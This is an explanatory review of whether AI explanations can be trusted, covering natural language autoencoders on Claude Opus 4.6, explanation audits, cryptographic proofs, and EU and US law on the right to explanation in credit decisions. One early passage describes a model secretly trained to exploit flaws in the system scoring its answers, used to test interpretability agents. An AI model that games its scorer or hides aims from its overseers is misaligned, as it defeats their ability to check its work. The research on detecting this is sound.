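The descriptions can suggest causes that people would not have thought of. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before the model wrote any Russian, it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English, paired with replies still in the original language.

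Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by altering the model's activation. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description gave "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time. If the description had been unrelated to the coming rhyme, editing it should not have had such a specific effect.

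But many of the descriptions' claims are false. Claims about the text the model is reading are the easiest to check. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 descriptions' claims about themes were right, but only 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details were. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking any resulting idea by other means.

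Evidence on whether the autoencoder helps investigators is mixed. In one trial, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with the autoencoder found the root cause more often than those without it. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on ordinary behaviour in two smaller models, where neither it nor two other tools for reading activations helped an agent predict which edits to a prompt would change the response. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

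### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), the philosophers Šekrst and Geld give a reason to expect this result. They divide a description into a part that identifies an activation and a part that explains what the activation does. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the second part instead stated that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction. A false explanation can therefore score as well as a true one.

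Researchers tested an explanation of how Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The explanation would have failed this test if the answer had stayed the same or changed to something unrelated.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, strongly supports the criticism. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes training one autoencoder in the normal way and another on initial summaries that Claude had been asked to make false.

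| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible before the reward stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that its descriptions still quoted the last word correctly, which may be enough to locate most of the activation. Results could differ on a larger model, since Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims.

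Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support each case study with other evidence and never treat a good reconstruction as proof. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this but reply that other evidence is hardest to find when people most want the tool, such as when they suspect a model has a hidden aim. In the trial with the secretly trained model, the researchers could grade the agents' reports only because they had planted the answer.

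Šekrst and Geld recommend separating the two parts of each description and labelling every explanation a hypothesis until someone has tested it by altering the model. They also recommend publishing the error rate for claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims they can't. This estimate should be treated with caution because, as they concede, the two rates may differ.

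### Tests fixed in advance

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that good explanations would help people judge the model itself. Two models can get the same benchmark score while one relies on a shortcut that will fail in new circumstances. Validation normally covers only a model's outputs, so an explanation that revealed the shortcut would add to it. The paper requires claims about a model to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive if they are to be used this way.

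Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation program that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". Suppose a single artificial neuron controls the choice, and the doctors and the men in the training data are the same people. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Only sentences that break this pattern, such as one about a male nurse, can separate the two explanations. Lee and colleagues' argument is mostly about what such explanations could become, since they admit that many current findings don't meet their standard. For example, researchers studying a model on chat data found a feature linked to refusing requests, but it did not carry over to text from the web.

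*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in a model's errors and uses language models to propose causes. Before testing a cause, the system must record the claimed mechanism, the cases it applies to, the expected direction of the effect, the statistical test with a minimum effect, and the strength of evidence required. For example, the hypothesis "The model ignores short sounds" must specify which recordings depend on a short sound and which change to them should alter the model's answer. The system then runs the recorded test and marks the hypothesis as supported, refuted or inconclusive.

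EvalRx uses supported hypotheses to choose repairs, such as a new prompt or further training. Performance improved in all 12 combinations of model family and data type, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. This is good evidence for the repairs, because the system can test them on cases it has kept aside. The evidence for the explanations is weaker, because the system tests each hypothesis on the same cases that suggested it unless the user reserves extra data. Fixing the test in advance only partly prevents the system from fitting the explanation to those cases. A repair may also work for a reason unrelated to the diagnosis. For example, a prompt that asks a model to listen carefully could also improve its answers about long sounds.

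### When the reader can't test it

The housing caseworker has none of these tools. They can look up whether the tenancy runs until March and judge whether that is a good reason under the office's rules. If it is, the caseworker has grounds for the decision, and the model's text was a useful suggestion. But they still don't know why the model sorted the application as it did. If the applicant's surname affected the result, the sentence about the tenancy could still be true and reasonable, and the caseworker could approve one discriminatory result after another without noticing.

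Clinicians face the same problem, and researchers are building medical systems that depend on stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues found that 14 of the 35 medical papers in their sample treated chain of thought as a true account of how the model worked. Results from Mayne and colleagues suggest that a model's explanations have some value on average, even for questions about heart disease. But a clinician can't tell whether a given explanation is among the 5–15% that are badly misleading.

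People also give false reasons for their decisions, so their explanations deserve some suspicion too. In a 2005 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants explained why they had chosen a face that they had rejected. Clinicians still rely on their colleagues' explanations every day, but colleagues have track records, and few models have one for their explanations in a particular hospital or office. An organisation could build a track record much more easily for a model, because it can run the model again on an altered case.

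The housing office could have its software do this automatically. The caseworker would see, next to the sentence about the tenancy, whether the application becomes urgent when the tenancy ends next week. The office would still need to test factors that the explanation leaves out, such as surnames, on a regular sample of cases. Hospitals would have to choose their alterations more carefully, since a record with a single changed test result can describe a patient who could not exist. Mayne and colleagues found such medically inconsistent cases when they applied an earlier method to breast cancer data. A hospital could follow their solution and compare the model's answers for real past patients who differ in only one or two respects.

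## Checking explanations from a party one does not trust

A housing office can rerun its own model on an altered application, but an applicant or a charity that helps applicants can't. Whether an explanation is testable therefore depends partly on who wants to test it. An outsider who has only the refusal letter could check the hypothetical lender's claim, "with sufficient income, you would have received the loan", only by finding another applicant with the same payment record and sufficient income and learning what the lender decided. Such an applicant is easy to find if the model uses two inputs, but may not exist if it uses twenty.

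### Opposing interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative uses of explanations from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin cancer detection tool and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so the company has good reason to supply the most helpful explanations it can. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, perhaps as discriminatory. The bank gains nothing by revealing a weakness in its model. It also risks little by giving a poor explanation, because most applicants see only one and never learn whether the bank's explanations are usually right.

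The bank controls almost everything that determines the explanation. It trains the model and chooses the explanation method and its settings. For a method such as SHAP, it also supplies the reference data with which the method compares the applicant. Researchers have shown that providers can make the explanations of a biased model look harmless. Bordt and colleagues are more concerned with how much freedom a provider has without doing anything improper. On a data set of German credit applicants with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The bank can choose among such counterfactuals, and among attribution methods, which often disagree.

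The choice of reference data has a similar effect at the invented lender, which can correctly calculate two different sets of SHAP values for the refused applicant. If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, the values are −3/8 for income and +1/8 for arrears. If it compares the applicant only with people who have no arrears, the average score is 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the values become −1/2 for income and 0 for arrears.

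Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner can reject unreasonable methods and inconsistent explanations but can't identify a uniquely correct one. This limit is a bigger problem for attributions than for counterfactuals, because anyone who can run the bank's model can check whether each of the 100 counterfactuals is true. The examiner would still struggle to show that the bank should have chosen a different true counterfactual.

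### Auditing with collected cases

Applicants could pool their letters, or a regulator could obtain a random sample of decisions and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines what an auditor can learn from such a sample without any other access to the model.

In this kind of audit, an explanation consists of a region R around the applicant's case and a simple rule g that should reproduce the model's decision f for everyone in the region. Anchors fit this description exactly, since the region contains everyone who meets the anchor's condition and the rule gives them all the same decision as the applicant. Gradients and LIME fit more loosely, as linear rules for a small area around the case. SHAP values come with neither a region nor a rule, so the audit cannot check them.

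The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

local loss = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R )

Suppose a letter gives the rule "we refuse applicants who earn under £20,000 and have been in their job for less than two years". If 400 other people in the sample meet both conditions and the lender approved 60 of them, the estimated local loss is 15%. The auditor chooses a threshold γ for an unacceptable local loss, and the explainability loss is the share of all explanations that reach it:

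L(γ) = P( local loss ≥ γ )

With a threshold of 10%, the letter above counts as a bad explanation. If 50 letters in 1,000 are bad by this standard, L(γ) is 5%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this measure to the average local loss because an average could hide a few terrible explanations among many good ones.

A low explainability loss is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the provider's explanations, because even a region that contains only the applicant has a local loss of zero.

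### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor can check a rule only against cases that fall inside its region. Suppose a model has 20 independent features, each uniformly distributed, and a rule's region covers half the range of every feature. The region then holds only (1/2)²⁰ of the population, or about one case in a million. A sample of 100,000 records would contain on average about 0.1 other cases from the region, with about a 91% chance of containing none. If the rule restricted only three features to half their range, the region would hold an eighth of the population, and the auditor would have about 12,500 cases in the same sample.

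Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the population in the smallest region the locality, λ. Their main theorem concerns an auditor who wants an estimate of L(γ) between

L(γ(1 + ε₁)) − ε₂ and L(γ(1 − ε₁)) + ε₂,

where ε₁ allows some error in the threshold and ε₂ some error in the answer. Let ε be the larger of the two. The theorem assumes that both are below 1/48, that γ is below 1/3 and λ below ε₂², and that the data meet a mild condition, which a continuously varying feature such as body weight would satisfy. Then for any auditing procedure there are a model and a set of anchor-like explanations with locality λ for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least 1/3 if the number of cases n is no more than

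c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. An auditor cannot avoid this requirement by combining rough estimates from many thinly populated regions. The proof constructs models that the auditor cannot tell apart at all without seeing on the order of 1/ε cases in the same region.

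They also prove that an audit can succeed if the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the sample in two and uses the cases in one part to check the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this takes at most about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases. With γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.25 and ε₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 4,400 if every region holds at least a tenth of the population. If the smallest holds a millionth, it gives about 400 million.

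In some problems, accurate explanations have to be extremely local. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three closely nested spheres and a model that labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. They prove that, for a case on the outer sphere, any linear rule in a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that share is less than one person in a billion.

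*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach and reaches a compatible result. It studies when the average label in the neighbourhood of each case can be learned from a random sample. For an anchor, this means learning its precision. If there are many small, separate neighbourhoods, this can require a very large sample or even be impossible.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg overstate these results when they conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. The lower bound describes the worst case, and its constant c₀ is only about 1/2,600, so with tolerances of 1% the guaranteed minimum is far below 1/λ. They concede that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, and a rule with three conditions may cover many people even in a table with hundreds of features. Their conclusion is more convincing for images, where any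 two photographs differ in thousands of pixels, although they argue for it there without measuring locality.

### Can explanations make an audit easier?

An auditor who is allowed to run the model on chosen cases can check an anchor much more easily, because they can create cases inside its region instead of waiting for them to turn up. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 random cases from the region are enough to estimate the anchor's precision to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. But the auditor needs to know how applicants are distributed within the region.

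Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this much access should ignore the explanations. If the worry is discrimination, the examiner can test the decisions for it directly, using data and measures that the provider did not choose. Such a fairness audit won't tell a refused applicant what to change, but it doesn't depend on honest explanations from the provider.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives a more hopeful answer. It considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as gender. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of cases that differ only in gender and look for a pair that gets different decisions. If 1% of pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one.

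For a linear model, a single counterfactual can replace all this work if it is the closest one. The shortest way across a straight boundary is at right angles to it, so the closest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the model. It therefore changes gender, at least slightly, if and only if gender has any weight. Anchors are less dependable. In the worst case they give no information beyond the decisions themselves, but in an experiment on census data, typical anchors cut the number of queries needed to learn a linear model by more than half.

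Yadav and colleagues also audited decision trees that reported the path leading to each decision. They repeated each audit 1,000 times.

| Data and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Forest cover, 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

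Across all ten trees tested, the average number of queries an auditor needed with explanations ranged from 2 to 54. These savings are large, but every tree used the feature in question, so the figures measure how fast an auditor finds a sensitivity that exists. To establish that a tree never uses gender, the auditor may have to explore the whole tree.

The results also assume that the provider answers truthfully and has agreed on the explanation method beforehand. If the provider might lie, the auditor must check the explanations too, which can eliminate the advantage. By the same statistical bound, estimating one anchor's precision to within 1 percentage point takes about 18,400 cases, compared with 300 pairs for finding a 1% sensitivity directly. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without anchors when the provider is likely to lie, and Bordt and colleagues give similar advice.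 With counterfactuals, the hard part is confirming that no closer one exists.

### What a provider could disclose

A provider can make its explanations easier to check without publishing its whole model. The ways to do this differ in what an outsider can establish and in how much the provider reveals.

| Remedy | What an outsider can establish | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| An appointed auditor may run the model | Whether explanations hold for chosen cases, and whether a given input affects decisions | The auditor may learn part of the model from its answers |
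| An appointed auditor may also inspect the model, code and data | How the provider produced the explanations, and what other choices would have given | High, but limited to the auditor |
| The provider fixes the explanation method in advance | That the provider did not choose the method to suit a particular decision, if someone confirms that it kept to its choice | Very low |
| The provider publishes stability bounds | How the model behaves near the case, if the bounds are true | Some facts about the model's shape |
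| The provider supplies a cryptographic proof | That it ran the stated method on the committed model | The model's type and size, but not its parameters |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least have black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs, because this gives concrete evidence about the particular system. It also warns that overly broad access can harm a company's competitive position. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for white-box and outside-the-box access as well. White-box access lets an auditor see the model's parameters, internal activity and gradients, so the auditor could recompute a gradient explanation exactly. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material such as code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor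 checking SHAP values usually needs some of this surrounding material too, because the values depend on the reference data.

Bressan and colleagues prove that learning average labels can be impossible even for someone who knows the model perfectly, because the averages also depend on the population. For example, an auditor with the lender's model but no data on its applicants could confirm a counterfactual but not an anchor's precision.

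To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters. Secure research rooms and legal duties of confidentiality, which other industries already use for audits, would add protection. Applicants would still have to trust the auditor. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that many examiners will have the staff to analyze a system built by a large team.

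A regulator could fix in advance the explanation method, settings and type of reference data that every lender must use. This would prevent a lender from trying several methods on a refusal and sending the most convenient result. It would reveal little confidential information unless the reference data themselves are confidential. But there is often no obvious best method to require. Lenders could also still choose among equally accurate models, whose explanations may differ even where their predictions agree.

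The kind of stability bound that Günther and colleagues propose for gradients can also make counterfactuals informative, provided the lender reports the score at the counterfactual. Suppose a lender approves scores above 0.5, and the counterfactual is an income of £45,000 with a score of 0.6. If the score can change by at most 0.02 per £1,000 of income, any income above £40,000 and below £50,000 would also secure the loan, with everything else unchanged. The lender has to reveal only one score and one limit for the applicant to learn about this whole range.

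Such a limit is hard for an outsider to confirm. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee that is easier to obtain. Its method uses random samples to estimate how often an attribution remains stable under changes of a given size, and works for any type of model. An auditor who can run the model could repeat the estimate, although even when the rate is high, the attribution may be unstable under some changes to a particular applicant's data.

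**Cryptographic proofs.** *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets a bank prove that it ran LIME correctly while keeping its model's parameters secret. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the parameters. The string doesn't reveal the parameters, but the bank can't later substitute others that match it. When a customer submits a case, the bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without disclosing the secret data behind it. The customer's software can check the proof.

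LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the case, so a bank that controlled the randomness could influence the explanation. In *ExpProof*, the bank commits to one random number in advance, the customer supplies another, and their sum determines the copies. Proving every step of LIME's fitting procedure would be slow, so the proof shows only that the final formula is close enough to the best possible one.

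In the tests, a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. A variant that first searches for the nearest change of decision took almost five minutes. The models were small, with two layers of 16 units or five to six decision trees, and the tests ran on a server with 64 processors. Converting the networks' parameters to a form the proof software could handle also reduced accuracy by about 1%. The method looks practical for a small credit model, but the tests don't show that it would be for a large one.

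A valid proof establishes that the bank followed its stated procedure, but not that the explanation is informative or even accurate. The invented lender could prove that it had fitted its LIME formula correctly, even though the formula gives the refused applicant the wrong score. A similar proof for SHAP would confirm the −3/8 for income without showing whether a higher income would help. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also does not show that the committed model is fair.

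Providers could instead prove claims about how the model behaves. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to certify the average result of a yes-or-no test over many generated cases. The model's owner runs most of the evaluations, and the auditor checks only a few. An anchor's precision and the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender were changed are both averages of this kind. The auditor still needs reliable results for the cases it checks, so the provider must allow some access to the model.

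## Explanations owed to the people affected by a decision

A refused loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model, but they may have a legal right to an explanation. In the European Union this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of its introductory text, so lawyers long disagreed about whether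 people had a right to one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on these articles in two cases about credit scores. The first, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided who owes the information. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If it had ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no information about the logic behind her score, and the lender would have had none to give her.

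The ruling places the duty to explain on the party that can run the model, so a true explanation is at least possible. But the ruling covers only scores that play a determining role in the decision. If a bank's staff genuinely weigh the score against other information, Article 22 may not apply.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The second case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had to give her more information, or at least a proper reason for withholding it. The agency provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the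 agency had complied, so CK went back to court.

The Vienna court that heard CK's case suspected that the explanation she had received was false. It suggested very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose: the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify these disclosures.

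The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether information is meaningful only if the person can check that it is accurate, meaning that the decision was based on it. Without this requirement, the Vienna court argued, any organisation could give false information and the right would be useless.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed a genuine right to an explanation, whose main purpose is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual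 explanation.

This goes further than some earlier rulings. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an Amsterdam appeal court had required only the aggregate weights that apply across all cases. At the invented lender, which multiplies income by payment record, such weights would show that the two inputs matter equally, so the refused applicant with no arrears would not learn that income alone had decided the case.

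The CJEU did not directly answer whether CK must be able to verify the explanation itself. It treated verification as checking that her personal data were correct, which she can do by requesting a copy under another part of Article 15. The words "actually applied" do make faithfulness a legal requirement, so an invented explanation would break the law. The judges added that if the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch between the two results, the agency would have to explain it. CK still has no clear right to the formula and list of scores that would let her check whether the explanation is true.

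A data protection authority or court is better placed than the affected person to check an explanation. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Austrian law instead excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that this blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. The case-by-case procedure is meant to balance competing rights, but an authority that holds the formula and the data could also use them to recalculate a score. Article 58 of the GDPR separately allows data protection authorities to obtain any information they need for their work, so they can test an explanation if somebody complains and they have the staff to do it.

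### The AI Act and consumer credit

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a manager reads a system's ranking and then rejects a job applicant.

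It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed many of the Act's duties, partly because technical standards were late (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not in any of the postponed chapters. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a deployer could argue that none of these systems legally counts as high-risk.

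Even when the right applies fully, the explanation will be difficult to check. The deployer owes the explanation but may know only what the provider has disclosed, so an employer, for example, could pass on a false explanation in good faith. Article 86 also gives the affected person no access to the system.

Górski argues that credit scoring falls outside Article 86, because the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For credit, that law is the new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. Its Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer may also give their point of view and ask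 the lender to review the decision.

The directive is broader than Article 22 because the processing need only be involved in the assessment. But Górski finds the content of the right vague. The "logic" could mean anything from the bare fact that the lender used an AI system to a full set of formulas. No behaviour of the model would contradict the first explanation, and few consumers could use the second. Since the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, courts may decide that it also requires a true explanation. The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, which were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

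### Specific reasons in the United States

American credit law required lenders to give reasons for refusals long before the current interest in AI, and the requirement applies whether a person or a model makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

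The commentary also accepts more than one method of choosing the reasons. A lender with a points system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for income and 10 for time in their job. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Income | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 10 | 10 |
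| Average of all applicants | 25 | 20 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 18 | 22 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in income (15 points) against all applicants, but in time in the job (12 points) against those who only just passed. A letter giving either reason would describe the points system correctly, but the applicant could not tell from it that the lender had a choice of comparison group.

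In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued guidance warning lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse vague reasons. In a footnote, the bureau added that because post hoc explanation methods approximate the model, lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents. Regulation B still requires accurate reasons, but lenders no longer have an explicit federal instruction to test the method that produces them. An applicant who suspects a false reason would normally have to complain to a regulator or sue to get evidence from inside the lender.

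Colorado has extended similar duties beyond credit. Its 2024 act on high-risk AI, which legislators have since revised, required deployers to give the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as employment and housing. It also let people correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. Tenants would need access to the system to check a stated reason, though they can check a rent record against their bank statements.

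### Changing one's situation or challenging the decision

Most of these laws aim to help people contest decisions, but research on explanations has concentrated on *recourse*, which means telling people what to change to get a better decision next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) contrast the two in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right to refuse and wants to become a better borrower, whereas one who contests the refusal believes that the lender misjudged them and that they would have repaid the loan.

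An explanation may show people how to get a different decision in future without helping them contest the one they received. For example, telling an applicant who earns £30,000 that "With an income of £45,000, you would have received the loan" gives them a target to work towards, but little help in arguing that £30,000 should have been enough.

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own principles. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay but can't know in advance who will, so it approves anyone whose estimated probability of repayment is above a threshold it has set. This gives four levels at which the lender may have gone wrong, and an error at the top level is the strongest ground for a challenge.

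| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would in fact have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | Given the applicant's true data, the real probability of repayment is above the threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender makes a wrong decision for some set of data close to the applicant's |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some set of data close to the applicant's |

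A lender's refusal can be reasonable given the available data and still be wrong about the outcome. For example, a lender may refuse an applicant whose data give a 10% chance of repayment, and the applicant may then win the lottery and would have been able to repay in full. The lender could not have known this when it made the decision.

### An error somewhere nearby

People often judge a model by comparing its explanations with rules of thumb, such as that similar people should get the same decision or that a higher income should help. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation conflicts with a rule of thumb that is correct, the model must be wrong about some case similar to the applicant's, but not necessarily about the applicant's own. The conflict alone therefore gives weaker grounds for challenging the decision than it seems to.

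An example based on the one in their proofs shows why. Suppose a lender scores financial strength from 0 to 1, and a person's true probability of repayment equals their score, x. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of repayment is above 50%. Its model estimates this probability as 2x for people who score below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it wrongly treats the strongest applicants as bad risks.

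| Position x | True probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.49 | 49% | 98% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.90 | 90% | 20% | Refuse | Approve |

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant at 0.20 that the lender would have approved them at 0.26. The applicant objects that such a small difference should not change the decision, and they are right. But the lender's mistake is that it would approve someone at 0.26, when it should refuse both applicants.

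Near the applicant at 0.60, LIME's linear formula is 2 − 2x, so greater financial strength appears to count against people. That is plainly wrong, yet the lender is right to approve this applicant and everyone close to them. LIME produces the same formula near 0.90, where the lender wrongly refuses. The formula therefore shows that the model has a fault, but not which decisions are wrong because of it.

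The model approves everyone between 0.26 and 0.74, so this range is an anchor with 100% precision for the applicant at 0.55. A loan officer knows that the lender should refuse anyone below 0.5, so the anchor must be wrong for some people, such as the applicant at 0.49, although the approval at 0.55 is correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues also give an example from real German credit data. A model rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382, and LIME's explanation likewise indicated that asking for more money helped. The model was a decision tree of unlimited depth with an accuracy of 68%. Approving every applicant would have been more accurate, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. Few banks would use such a model, but an applicant who saw only this explanation would have good reason to suspect that something was wrong.

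The proofs concern whether an explanation *guarantees* that the decision is wrong, which is a high standard. If two nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision and get different ones, the lender has misjudged one of them. Without further information, either applicant might reasonably think there is an even chance that it was them, which is enough to justify asking for a human review. The weak point in this argument is the rule of thumb that nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision. Any lender with a fixed threshold must separate some people who are almost the same, so a close counterfactual doesn't by itself indicate a mistake.

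The argument also concerns only errors about who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest decisions on ethical grounds too, but leave these aside. In such a challenge, a single true counterfactual may be the best evidence an applicant could have. If it shows that changing only the applicant's gender would have secured the loan, the applicant has evidence of discrimination, and it would not help the lender to prove that its risk estimate was accurate.

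### Evidence for reversing a refusal

In place of the usual explanations, Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence. The first is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about the applicant. Developers make many choices that the data do not settle, such as the random starting point for training. Suppose a lender repeats its training procedure 100 times with different choices, and 70 of the resulting models refuse an applicant while 30 approve. If refusal is the right decision, 30% of the models are wrong, and if approval is right, 70% are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person:

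chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

A split like this is a strong reason for a human review, because the refusal may have depended on an arbitrary choice, but a weaker reason for automatic approval, since the 70 models may be right. Even if all 100 models agree, they may be making the same mistake because they learned from the same flawed data, and the formula would still give a minimum of zero. The applicant also has to trust the lender's count. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw the models at random and without looking at the applicant's data, but an outsider could not tell whether a lender had done so.

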